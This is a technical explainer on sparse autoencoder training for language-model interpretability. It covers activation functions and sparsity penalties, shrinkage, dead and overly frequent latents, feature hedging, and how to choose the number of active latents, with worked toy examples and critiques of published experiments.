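The slope formula also shows that a shared threshold, as in BatchTopK, could be a disadvantage when latents receive different amounts of interference, because they then need different thresholds. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is exactly $\theta$. If the feature is present with that strength, firing lowers the squared error by $\theta^2$. If the pre-activation comes from interference by features that other latents already reconstruct, firing raises the error by $\theta^2$. With no such false alarms and $\lambda = 0.01$, the best threshold is 0.1. If a quarter of the firings at the threshold are false alarms, the average benefit is only $\theta^2/2$, and the best threshold rises to 0.14.

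In the original comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 8 billion tokens for each. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than gated SAEs did, and the same amount as TopK SAEs or slightly less. The latents of all three designs scored similarly on human and automated ratings of interpretability.

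Bussmann and colleagues reported a different ranking, with BatchTopK beating both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting, 16 active latents. They trained every SAE on 1 billion tokens, which may have been too few for JumpReLU. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post from October 2025, reports that the original recipe needs about 2 billion tokens, and that raising the penalty seems to have no effect for the first billion or so. The post therefore weakens the case that BatchTopK's activation rule is better, but it supports the more practical claim that BatchTopK is much easier to train.

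Bussmann and colleagues also object that nobody can set a JumpReLU SAE's sparsity directly, so reaching a target means training repeatedly with different values of $\lambda$. But the JumpReLU paper describes an alternative penalty, $\lambda(\lVert f \rVert_0 / L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, which steers training towards a chosen number of active latents.

### Penalties that level off

A compromise between penalising size and penalising the count is a function that rises steeply near zero and then flattens, such as $\lambda \tanh(cf)$. It has an ordinary gradient, and it hardly changes for strong activations. Setting the derivative of the one-latent loss to zero gives the shortfall

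$$x - f = \frac{\lambda c}{2}\left(1 - \tanh^2(cf)\right).$$

With $c = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the tanh penalty has the same slope at zero as the L1 penalty in the running example. It causes almost no shrinkage in strong features but still shrinks weak ones. The feature of strength 1 now gets an activation of 0.9999, while the feature of strength 0.15 gets only 0.055, compared with 0.05 under L1, and the feature of strength 0.08 still gets 0.

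In an early trial described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), SAEs with a tanh penalty reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret, and the team set the idea aside. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes the penalty in a recipe for JumpReLU SAEs, with $c = 4$ and a suggested final $\lambda$ of 20. The recipe scales the data so that activations with $n$ coordinates have an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, or 64 for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

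The formula gives a limit on the shrinkage these settings can leave. A positive activation is stable only if the loss curves upwards there, which requires

$$\lambda c^2 \tanh(cf)\left(1 - \tanh^2(cf)\right) \le 1.$$

Substituting this into the shortfall bounds it by $1/(2c\tanh(cf))$. For a large $\lambda$, every stable activation is big enough that the tanh is nearly 1, so the bound is about $1/(2c) = 0.125$. A feature of strength 1.02 would lose this much, or 12% of its size. A weaker feature would get no activation, and a feature of strength 2 would lose about 0.00002. A latent lowers the total loss only when its feature is stronger than about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, where the shortfall is negligible.

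This calculation assumes each activation can take its best value independently. A real encoder sets a latent's weak and strong activations with the same weights and bias, and Anthropic's recipe, unlike the original, lets the gradient at the threshold reach those weights and that bias. Pressure on weak activations could therefore lower the strong ones too. Anthropic published the recipe without benchmarks, so 0.125 is only a calculated limit for the ideal case. The October 2025 post reports that the recipe trains far more easily than the original and works even in toy models, where its author had never got the original to work.

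### Latents that fire too often

Anthropic's first tanh SAEs had a problem with latents that fired on more than 10% of inputs. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more of these latents than gated SAEs do, and people find such latents harder to interpret. In the Gemma 2 9B experiments, they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most about 79 of 131,000 latents. If there were 79, they would account for about eight or more of the active latents on an average token.

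One possible explanation is that an L1 penalty strongly discourages latents that fire both often and strongly, whereas a count penalty is the same for every firing, strong or weak. This would explain why gated SAEs, which keep an L1 penalty on their gates, have fewer such latents. Anthropic considered a similar theory, which implied that a strong enough tanh penalty would eliminate the frequent latents, but the penalty did not eliminate them.

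Very frequent latents also complicate comparisons of reconstruction quality. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that gated SAEs may already be close to the best reconstruction an SAE can achieve without such latents. If so, part of JumpReLU's advantage over gated SAEs comes from the latents that people find hardest to interpret.

### Latents that never fire

Dead latents, the opposite problem, waste width, and removing the L1 penalty does not eliminate them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in TopK SAEs trained without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. Anthropic's 2025 recipe instead puts a tiny penalty on latents that stay off, which gives them a gradient.

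L1 SAEs have dead latents too. In its 2024 notes, Anthropic attributes them to the L1 penalty, which kills latents before they learn a useful direction. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a geometric explanation. When decoder directions overlap heavily, the optimal activations under the L1 penalty are very sensitive to the input. If two active latents have directions with a cosine of 0.99, moving the input by 0.01 can move the pair of activations by 0.1. They argue that a one-layer encoder cannot follow such sharp changes, so training pushes some latents' pre-activations below zero, where the ReLU has no gradient and the latents never recover.

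Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE), adds a small penalty on squared activations, which limits the sensitivity. It also weakens the L1 penalty on latents that are already active on average. They compared it with TopK on Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model and approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, AEN-SAE | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
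| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

Chaudhry and colleagues trained every SAE without the usual measures for reviving dead latents, so their TopK figures for Llama are weak evidence about TopK SAEs as people normally train them. The share of dead latents, 80% to 88%, is close to what Gao and colleagues saw when they also left those measures out. The Llama runs also used only about 400 million tokens for 131,072 latents, which may be too few for rare features to appear often enough. The AEN-SAE had fewer dead latents but explained much less of the variance than TopK, less than half as much at an L0 of 32.

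The experiments give stronger evidence for the role of overlap than for that of L1. On synthetic data with unrelated directions, all the designs worked reasonably well. When the directions had an average cosine of about 0.9, TopK, which has no L1 penalty, lost 97.7% of its latents at 16 active per input, and the AEN-SAE lost 40.9%.

The shrinkage results from the same experiments are less favourable to penalties on activation size. Plain L1 SAEs on Pythia-70M lost up to about 25% of their activations' magnitude at an L0 of 22. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that an idealised AEN-SAE has no L1 shrinkage in the limit of long training, but the trained version scored 0.876 on their shrinkage measure at an L0 of 128, compared with 0.954 for TopK (higher is better).

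### Correct sizes along wrong directions

Gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs largely remove the shrinkage. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU with a count penalty remove its cause, gated SAEs keep it out of the output, and a tanh penalty confines it to weak activations. None of them recovers a feature too weak to pass the threshold.

But an SAE can pass every test for shrinkage and still have the wrong dictionary. Suppose two perpendicular features each fire at strength 1, never together, and an SAE has a single latent that points halfway between them and so matches neither. The best activation on either input is 0.71, which reconstructs half of the feature that is present and adds an equal amount of the one that is absent. The squared length of the reconstruction is 0.5, and so is its dot product with the input, so $\gamma$ is exactly 1. Refitting would leave the activation at 0.71, because that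 value already minimizes the error along the latent's direction.

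## Why does a dictionary that is too narrow mix correlated features?

Hedging is the mixing of correlated features in one latent. It comes from the reconstruction error, so gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs don't remove its cause, because they change only the penalty and the activation function. The smallest example that Chanin and colleagues studied has one latent and two features, and we can solve it exactly with a little algebra.

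### The conditional-probability rule

Call the features A and B. They have perpendicular unit directions $v_A$ and $v_B$, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. Suppose the SAE's only latent fires exactly when A is present, always with the same activation. The SAE then outputs the decoder bias when the latent is off, and the bias plus the latent's contribution when it is on.

The squared error is lowest when each output equals the average of the inputs that produce it. Inputs without A average $P(B \mid \neg A)\,v_B$, and inputs with A average $v_A + P(B \mid A)\,v_B$. The latent has to supply the difference:

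$$v_A + \big[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \neg A)\big]\,v_B.$$

So the latent represents A alone only if B is equally common with and without A. A positive correlation adds some of B to the latent, and a negative one subtracts some.

The average is the best output because squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately. If B is present on 20% of inputs, never reconstructing it gives a mean squared error of 0.20. Adding 0.2 of B to every reconstruction creates a small error on the other 80% of inputs but lowers the mean squared error to 0.16.

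Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on four versions of these data, with A present on 25% of inputs. They described the results in *Feature Hedging: Another way correlated features break SAEs*, a blog post that preceded the paper.

| Relation | $P(B \mid A)$ | $P(B \mid \neg A)$ | Predicted amount of B in the latent | What the trained latent contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | A only |
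| Hierarchy (B is A's child) | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | about a quarter as much B as A |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | slightly less B than in the hierarchy |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a negative amount of B |

The signs agree in all four cases. The rule also predicts the decoder bias when the features were independent. The bias should equal the average input without A, $0.2\,v_B$, and the trained bias did point along B with a length of 0.2. The bias also hedges because it behaves like a latent that is always on.

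However, the rule gets the sizes wrong. It predicts half as much B under positive correlation as in the hierarchy, but the trained latent had only slightly less. The discrepancy arises because the rule assumes a constant activation. Once a latent points partly along B, it can also fire more strongly when B is present, which makes a larger tilt worthwhile.

A geometric argument gives the right sizes. A single latent can produce reconstructions only along one line, so the lowest possible squared error belongs to the line that fits the data best, which statisticians call the first principal component. Its angle $\theta$ from $v_A$ satisfies

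$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{\text{Var}(A) - \text{Var}(B)}, \qquad \text{Cov}(A,B) = P(A)\,P(\neg A)\,\big[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \neg A)\big].$$

The bracket is the same as before, so the signs don't change. The formula gives 0.25 of B per unit of A for the hierarchy and 0.23 for the positive correlation, in line with the trained SAEs. Halving the bracket makes little difference because B is also more common in the second dataset (12.5% of inputs instead of 5%), which brings its variance closer to A's and makes the best line tilt more easily.

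### How much error the tilt saves

Chanin and colleagues also plotted the error at every possible angle for a hierarchy in which the parent A appears alone on 30% of inputs and with its child B on another 10%. B implies A, although a figure caption in the paper reverses this. The latent has unit length, its encoder and decoder share one direction, and there is no bias.

If the latent points at an angle $\theta$ from $v_A$ towards $v_B$, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ when A is alone and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both are present. The mean is

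$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent points exactly along the parent, and the error is 0.100, all of it from the missing child. A small tilt lowers the error by about $0.2\,\theta$ on inputs with both features and raises it by about $0.3\,\theta^2$ on inputs with A alone, so the correct direction can't minimize the error. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, or about 17 degrees. Pointing equally at both features gives an error of 0.150, which is worse than the correct direction.

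In general, $\tan 2\theta$ is twice the probability of both features divided by the probability of the parent alone, so it is zero only if the child never appears. The post derives a quadratic equation for the same optimum and uses more frequent features. A appears alone on 35% of inputs, and both features appear on 20%. The best latent then tilts by 24 degrees, which cuts the error from 0.20 to 0.11.

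The error could exceed 17 degrees in an SAE for a language model, which presumably leaves out many features. If a latent picks up 0.05 of each of 100 perpendicular features, its direction is off by about 27 degrees, even though each component is too small to notice. The post includes a small experiment with 20 features and five latents. The latents mostly matched the five most common features, but each also contained components of the others, in both the encoder and the decoder.

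Giving the toy SAE a second latent removed the hedging. With two latents and the same weak L1 penalty, it recovered both features perfectly whether their correlation was positive or negative. This is the best evidence that narrow width causes the mixing, since nothing else changed. (In a hierarchy, the second latent can lead to absorption instead.)

### When a stronger L1 penalty helps

A high enough L1 penalty can remove hedging when the positive correlation between features is weak, but not when the features form a hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues found that the penalty doesn't help with negative correlations either.

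The difference depends on whether the latent fires when B appears without A. Under positive correlation, a latent that points partly towards B also fires on B alone, which occurs on 7.5% of inputs in the example. This would raise the average number of active latents from 0.25 to 0.325. If the sparsity penalty is strong, the extra firings can add more to the loss than the improved reconstruction removes.

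In a hierarchy, B never appears without A, so tilting causes no extra firings. It does make the latent more active on inputs with both features, which increases the L1 penalty. But in the 17-degree example, this increase cancels the benefit of tilting only at $\lambda = 2$, where shrinkage also reduces the activation for A alone to zero. Any $\lambda$ small enough for the latent to still fire on A alone therefore leaves some hedging.

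The sparsity penalty discourages mixing even less when the features are negatively correlated, because the negative component of B in the encoder lowers the latent's activation when both features are present and can't make the latent fire on B alone.

When the correlation is positive, even a latent that never fires on B alone has a best contribution of $v_A + 0.1\,v_B$, by the conditional-probability rule. An L1 penalty shortens that vector without changing its direction. The penalty should therefore be able to remove B from the encoder but not entirely from the decoder, although Chanin and colleagues describe the SAE as learning the correct features. With a weak correlation, the remaining B component may be too small to see.

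### What if the error is not squared?

If squaring the error causes hedging, training on the unsquared distance between input and reconstruction should reduce it. In the earlier example, where B is on in 20% of inputs, adding 0.2 of B to every reconstruction lowers the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.16 but raises the average distance from 0.20 to 0.32.

The 17-degree example changes in the same way. The average distance is 0.10 when the latent points exactly at the parent, and any tilt increases it. With one child and no bias, the parent's direction is best when the child accompanies the parent less than about 41% of the time, above which the halfway direction is better.

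Plain distance can have several local minima, which makes it awkward to train on from the start. The post proposes "snap loss", which trains on the squared error first and switches to plain distance once the latents are close to the features. Snap loss fixed all the single-latent toy cases, including the decoder bias. In the 20-feature experiment, it worked when the less common features appeared on about 10% of inputs, but not at 15%. It also failed for a parent that never appears without at least one of its 14 children, because the SAE then has no example of the parent alone.

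For SAEs trained on a language model, snap loss did not noticeably change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, or scores on a set of standard benchmarks. Chanin and colleagues infer that hedging in real SAEs is either very large or too small to notice. Because these possibilities are nearly opposite, the experiment provides little evidence about how common hedging is.

### Hedging degree

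In a language model, Chanin and colleagues look for hedging by adding latents, which should draw pieces of missing features out of the old ones. Their measure is called hedging degree. They take a trained SAE, add $N$ randomly initialized latents and continue training. The measure is how much of the movement in the old decoder directions lies in the space that the new directions span. If $\delta_i$ is the change in old latent $i$'s decoder direction and $P_N$ is the projection onto that space, this amount, as a share of all the movement, is

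$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert P_N\,\delta_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2}.$$

A share near 1 means the old latents moved almost entirely along the new directions. Movement unrelated to those directions would still give a small positive share. In Gemma-2-2b, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, 64 random directions should contain about 2.8% ($64/2304$) of any change.

The post's first test on Gemma-2-2b started with an L1 SAE of only 64 latents and added 64 at a time until it had 512. Between 40% and 50% of the change in the old latents lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size. The share fell as the SAE grew.

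The paper extended the test to SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, adding 64 latents to each. Hedging degree was higher in narrower SAEs, as the theory predicts, and no SAE scored zero. But part of this trend could arise because 64 latents are half the size of the smallest dictionary and a thousandth of the largest, so adding them disturbs the smallest much more. The score also depends on the number of latents added, $N$. For a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 latents, hedging degree kept rising until Chanin and colleagues had added about 250, so scores are comparable only at the same $N$.

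BatchTopK SAEs showed more hedging than L1 SAEs. This may be because an L1 penalty discourages some positive hedging, as in the toy case, and BatchTopK has no such penalty. If so, dropping the L1 penalty to avoid shrinkage also removes a modest protection against mixing correlated features.

The comparison changes several things at once, though. By default, the BatchTopK SAEs had 25 active latents per input and the L1 SAEs about 50, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that allowing too few active latents causes mixing by itself. The BatchTopK SAEs also used a learning rate about four times as high. And because BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents, each time a new latent fires, an old one can't, which changes the inputs that the old latents learn from. The experiment is good evidence that BatchTopK does not prevent hedging, but weaker evidence that it makes hedging worse.

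### The CSS latent

Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on Gemma-2-2b for 250 million tokens. They then added one latent and trained both the extended SAE and the original for another 250 million tokens.

The new latent fired on references in HTML code to CSS files, which control how web pages look. The old latent that lost the largest component of this new direction seems to track "rel", an HTML attribute that tells the browser what kind of file a link points to. Its strongest examples include links to CSS files and to a manifest, which is a different kind of file.

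This fits a hierarchy in which CSS is one of several things a "rel" link can refer to. Before the extension, the "rel" latent would have carried some of the CSS feature because CSS had no latent of its own. The example is a good illustration, but it is one pair out of 8,192 possible ones, and Chanin and colleagues picked it because its shift was the largest. The top examples also don't show that the "CSS" feature is present only when "rel" is, which a strict hierarchy requires.

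### What else could move the old latents?

Old latents would drift with further training even if nobody added new ones. The case study controls for this by training the original SAE for just as long, and the growing-SAE experiment by training every width on the same 600 million tokens. Absorption could also change the old latents, but Chanin and colleagues argue that it would change the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder, so they measure the decoder.

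The random baseline is a weaker control. A language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and the changes to old ones will tend to follow the directions that vary most. If they all lay within 200 of the 2,304 dimensions, 64 unrelated directions in that space would contain about a third of the changes. The reported baseline of 2% is close to what random directions in all 2,304 dimensions would give, so it probably doesn't account for this uneven variation. Directions from a separately trained SAE would make a fairer comparison.

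A harder problem is that the first effect of any new latents on the old decoder must lie in the space those latents span, whatever kind they are. This is because an old decoder direction moves in proportion to its latent's activation times the remaining error, and new latents change that error only along their own directions. Once the bias has adjusted, the size of this first effect on the old decoder depends on how strongly the old and new activations covary.

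A high hedging degree therefore shows that old and new latents are active together either more often or less often than expected by chance. We can conclude that the old latents were hedging only if we also assume that the new latents represent features the old dictionary lacked.

This assumption does not always hold. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports an experiment in which latents from larger SAEs were inserted into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions when added, so they carried new information. Others worked only as replacements for latents the smaller SAE already had, and a few resembled several old latents at once, as a combination of them would. If a new latent represents "red triangle", an old latent for "red" may shift along the new latent's direction even if the old latent was correct.

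A useful check would be to sort the new latents this way before computing the hedging degree. Recording the sign of each shift would also help, because the share above counts movement towards and away from a new direction equally. If an old latent was hedging between positively correlated features, it should lose some of the new direction, as the "rel" latent did.

A latent that mixes two concepts may still describe the model correctly. Shi and colleagues discuss a setting in which the studied model itself merges correlated features. An SAE that reproduces the merged direction would describe the model accurately, even though its latents would not match the list of features behind the data. If adding latents later separated the two concepts, hedging degree would not distinguish this case from one in which the SAE introduced the mixture.

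### Can a finished SAE reveal its own hedging?

Extending an SAE and training it again takes a lot of compute, which is one reason Chanin and colleagues stopped at 65,536 latents and models of about two billion parameters. A test that needed only the finished SAE would be much more practical.

The length of the decoder bias looked like a promising measure. In the toy model, the bias collects a little of each missing feature, so it should shrink as the dictionary gets wider. As the post's Gemma SAE grew, its bias got shorter until the SAE had about 2,000 to 4,000 latents, then got longer again. In a published collection of SAEs for the same model, with widths from about 16,000 to a million, the bias generally shrank with width, but it was also shorter in SAEs with fewer active latents. The post has no good explanation for the link with active latents, so the length of the bias is not a usable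 measure yet.

*HiPACE* (2026), a paper on absorption, instead uses the angle between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. It describes hedging as a mismatch between these directions, and rules it out for a group of latents in Pythia-160m because the median cosine between them is 0.94. But Chanin and colleagues found that hedging tilts the encoder and decoder by roughly the same amount, and that a mismatch is typical of absorption. In the 17-degree example, the encoder and decoder are identical by construction, so their cosine is 1 however far the latent has turned from the parent.

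## Why does allowing too few active latents also mix features?

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still hedge. If it is allowed to activate fewer latents than there are features present, the reconstruction omits some features even though the dictionary contains them. Training can then reduce the squared error by adding pieces of the missing features to the latents that do fire.

### Five features, 1.8 active latents

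Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on their smallest synthetic dataset, which has five perpendicular features and a true L0 of 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. They used BatchTopK SAEs with five latents, one for each feature, so width was not a constraint.

With L0 set to 2, the SAE recovered all five features. With L0 set to 1.8, training moved away from the correct dictionary even though it started there, so a bad starting point couldn't explain the result. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up some of feature 0 but none of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, they picked up a negative amount of feature 0, and when it was zero, they picked up none. The mixing grew as the correlation got stronger and as L0 fell further below 2. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

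When the feature directions overlapped, the same pattern appeared with more noise. The researchers used an L0 of 1.9 in that version because 1.8 did too much damage.

### Why the correct dictionary is not a minimum

The paper proves two theorems about this. The first has two perpendicular features, A and B, and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can fire on any input. The encoder and decoder share their directions, and there are no biases. Suppose both features have strength 1, A appears alone with probability $P_A$, and both appear together with probability $P_{AB}$. Keep B's latent correct and tilt A's latent by an angle $\theta$ towards B. The mean squared error is

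$$E(\theta) = P_A \sin^2\theta + P_{AB}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

This is the same formula as for the single latent that tilted by 17 degrees, because when both features are present, A's latent takes the only slot and B's latent stays inactive. The slope at $\theta = 0$ is $-2P_{AB}$, so some mixing reduces the error if the two features ever occur together.

In the paper's numerical example, both probabilities are 0.4. The correct dictionary has an error of 0.40, and tilting A's latent by about 34 degrees reduces it to 0.154. Because B never appears alone in this example, the second latent could instead be a composed latent, which points halfway between the features and fires when both are present. This would reduce the error to zero.

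The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features, with one latent per feature and a TopK activation. It again assumes shared encoder and decoder directions and no biases, and it rules out ties between activations. If latent $i$ fires on some inputs where feature $j$ is active but TopK drops latent $j$, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Tilting latent $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$ supplies a little of the missing feature on those inputs, which lowers the error by about $2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of features $i$ and $j$. On every other input, the error changes only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.

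I would not lean on this theorem to explain the experiments, though, because its

 slope always favours a positive mixture. Strengths are positive, so $m_i m_j$ is too. A remark in the paper says that anti-correlated features reverse the direction, but this doesn't follow from the theorem, and neither does the absence of mixing between unrelated features.

The missing ingredient is probably the decoder bias. Suppose the bias supplies the average amount of feature $j$ on inputs where its latent is off. Tilting latent $i$ then helps only if it tends to fire when there is more of feature $j$ than that average. The slope becomes

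$$-2\,P(\text{latent } j \text{ off})\;\text{Cov}(a_i, m_j \mid \text{latent } j \text{ off}),$$

where $a_i$ is latent $i$'s activation. The sign now follows the correlation, as it did when the dictionary was too narrow. BatchTopK applies roughly one threshold to all inputs, so whether feature $j$ misses the cut doesn't depend on which other features are active. For independent features the covariance is therefore zero, which agrees with the experiment.

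Plain TopK should do worse than BatchTopK. If five independent features each fire 40% of the time, the true L0 is 2, but about 32% of inputs contain three or more of them, so TopK with $k = 2$ drops features on those inputs. The dropped features are missing precisely when other latents are firing, which makes the covariance positive even for unrelated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to carry over to TopK, but they didn't test it separately.

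### A correct dictionary that loses

The larger experiment has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 18, it learned some mixtures, but many of its latents were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and those for frequent features were the worst.

The researchers then limited the ground-truth SAE to five active latents and measured its error on 100,000 samples. The error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The ground-truth SAE's error comes from omitting about six of the eleven features active on an average input. Its bias is fixed at zero, but a rough calculation from the feature frequencies suggests that fitting the bias would reduce the error by less than 1. This is a distortion in the strict sense because the trained SAE has a lower error than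 the ground-truth SAE.

The standard way to compare SAE designs is to plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the design with the better curve. Below the true L0, this comparison would penalize a training method for finding the true features. In the 50-feature model, the ground-truth SAE reconstructs worse than the trained SAEs at every L0 below the true one. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explain more than twice as much variance, even though their latents bear little resemblance to any feature.

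When L0 is too low, a lower reconstruction error could mean either better features or more effective mixing, and the plot doesn't show which. Researchers still compare designs this way. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) ranks designs at an L0 of about 20 and 40 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 for that layer is 200 to 250. TopK had a lower error than JumpReLU at all three widths tested, for example 2.35 against 2.69 with 65,000 latents and an L0 of about 20. If the estimate is right, these results are weak evidence of which design found better features.

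### Too high is easier to repair than too low

An earlier post, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, shows both kinds of failure. Its data have 20 perpendicular features and a true L0 of about 5. Features 1 to 19 are each twice as likely to fire when feature 0 is active.

| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 3 | Even more of feature 0 in the other latents, and the more frequent half of them unusable |
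| 4 | Feature 0 mixed into all the other latents instead of having its own |
| 5 | All 20 features |
| 6 | Some slightly wrong latents, with no systematic mixing |
| 8 | Most latents wrong, with no systematic mixing |

When L0 is too high, many different dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so the loss doesn't favor the correct one. Lowering L0 removes this ambiguity. In one of the post's runs, $k$ decreased gradually from 10 to 2, and the SAE reached the correct dictionary at $k = 5$ but lost it as $k$ decreased further.

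Starting with a low L0 and raising it doesn't work as well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that if L0 drops too low, even temporarily, the SAE can get permanently stuck in a poor solution. The 20-feature example suggests why. Once feature 0 has no latent of its own and every other latent carries a piece of it, raising $k$ doesn't create the missing latent. Removing the piece from any one latent would increase the error until another latent learned to represent feature 0.

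Their procedure for adjusting L0 automatically during training therefore starts at a high value and lowers it. It does very well on toy models but needs a lot of tuning on language models. A different remedy, tested in the post, is to add the reconstruction errors at a low and a high L0. With $k = 4$ and $k = 8$ weighted equally, feature 0 got its own latent but some mixing remained. When $k = 8$ was weighted 20 times as heavily as $k = 4$, the SAE recovered all the features, although neither value was the true L0. This would be useful if it worked on language models, where a rough range for L0 is easier to guess than an exact value.

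### Choosing L0 by decoder similarity

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy. They compute the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions and take the average:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert,$$

where $h$ is the number of latents. If two otherwise perpendicular latents both contain some of feature 0, in amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, their cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of zero. Mixing one feature into many latents therefore raises the average. The amounts are multiplied, so a shared negative component raises it too.

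On the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to 11 when the researchers represented the features in only 40 dimensions, which made them overlap. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features are active at once on average. The latents were cleaner at that L0 than at others, but they still contained parts of the features that had no latent. So the correct L0 depends on the width, and using it does not remove the hedging caused by having too few latents.

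The language-model experiments used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, each trained on 500 million tokens, with three random seeds per setting. On layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, the elbow just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of around 200. Sparse probing performance on more than 100 classification tasks also peaked near that L0.

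The best evidence for the estimate is that two quite different measures agree, though neither is conclusive. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that this version of sparse probing is very repeatable, with scores for one SAE varying by only about 0.002 between random seeds. But a probe learns its own cutoff for each latent, so it doesn't penalise latents that fire too often. On synthetic data, most designs' latents matched the features' firing less well once L0 passed some optimum, but still matched their directions closely. Probing tracks directions better than firing, so it is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than one that is too high.

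The proxy has a similar bias, and it requires training a series of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, especially low ones, and suggest using it alongside probing where labelled data exist. It may be most valuable for models of biology or chemistry, where such data are scarce.

$c_{\text{dec}}$ could also miss light mixing. In Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions, random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017, and two latents would each need to contain about 0.13 of the same feature to produce that much similarity. The measure also counts all similarity between latents, whether or not mixing caused it. If the model represents "dog" and "cat" along similar directions, a correct dictionary should preserve that similarity, so the SAE with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ might not be the best one.

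### JumpReLU and BatchTopK

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the 50-feature model with Anthropic's 2025 recipe and found that a wide range of penalties produced an L0 close to the true value of 11.

A likely explanation is that the toy data leave a gap between signal and noise. Once a latent has the right direction, its pre-activation is near zero when its feature is absent and usually well above zero when it is present. Any threshold in between gives the same L0, and the penalty has to become quite large before dropping a real feature lowers the total loss. BatchTopK can't settle into this gap because it must keep a fixed number of activations per batch. In a language model, pre-activations from interference and from weak features may overlap, leaving no such gap.

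On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with each SAE trained on 1 billion tokens, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs behaved alike at low L0, where both had high decoder similarity and poor probing scores. At high L0, JumpReLU did much better at probing, and its decoder similarity rose much less. Decoder similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU, compared with about 200 for BatchTopK.

The researchers suspect this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. To look for signs of a poor shared threshold, they projected training inputs onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs. Most latents should be irrelevant to any given input, so the projections from a clean dictionary should cluster tightly around zero. The cluster was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a separate hump of large projections had appeared.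 They think this means an L0 of 750 is too low for some latents and too high for others.

JumpReLU's thresholds also became more varied as L0 rose, which fits this explanation. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because the two designs also used different losses and learning rates. In addition, Anthropic's recipe lets the gradient at the threshold reach the rest of the SAE, while BatchTopK's threshold gets no gradient. A BatchTopK SAE with a separately tuned threshold for each latent would be a more direct test.

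### Do most public SAEs have too low an L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. They collected the reported L0 (the average number of active latents) of SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and found that most were below 100.

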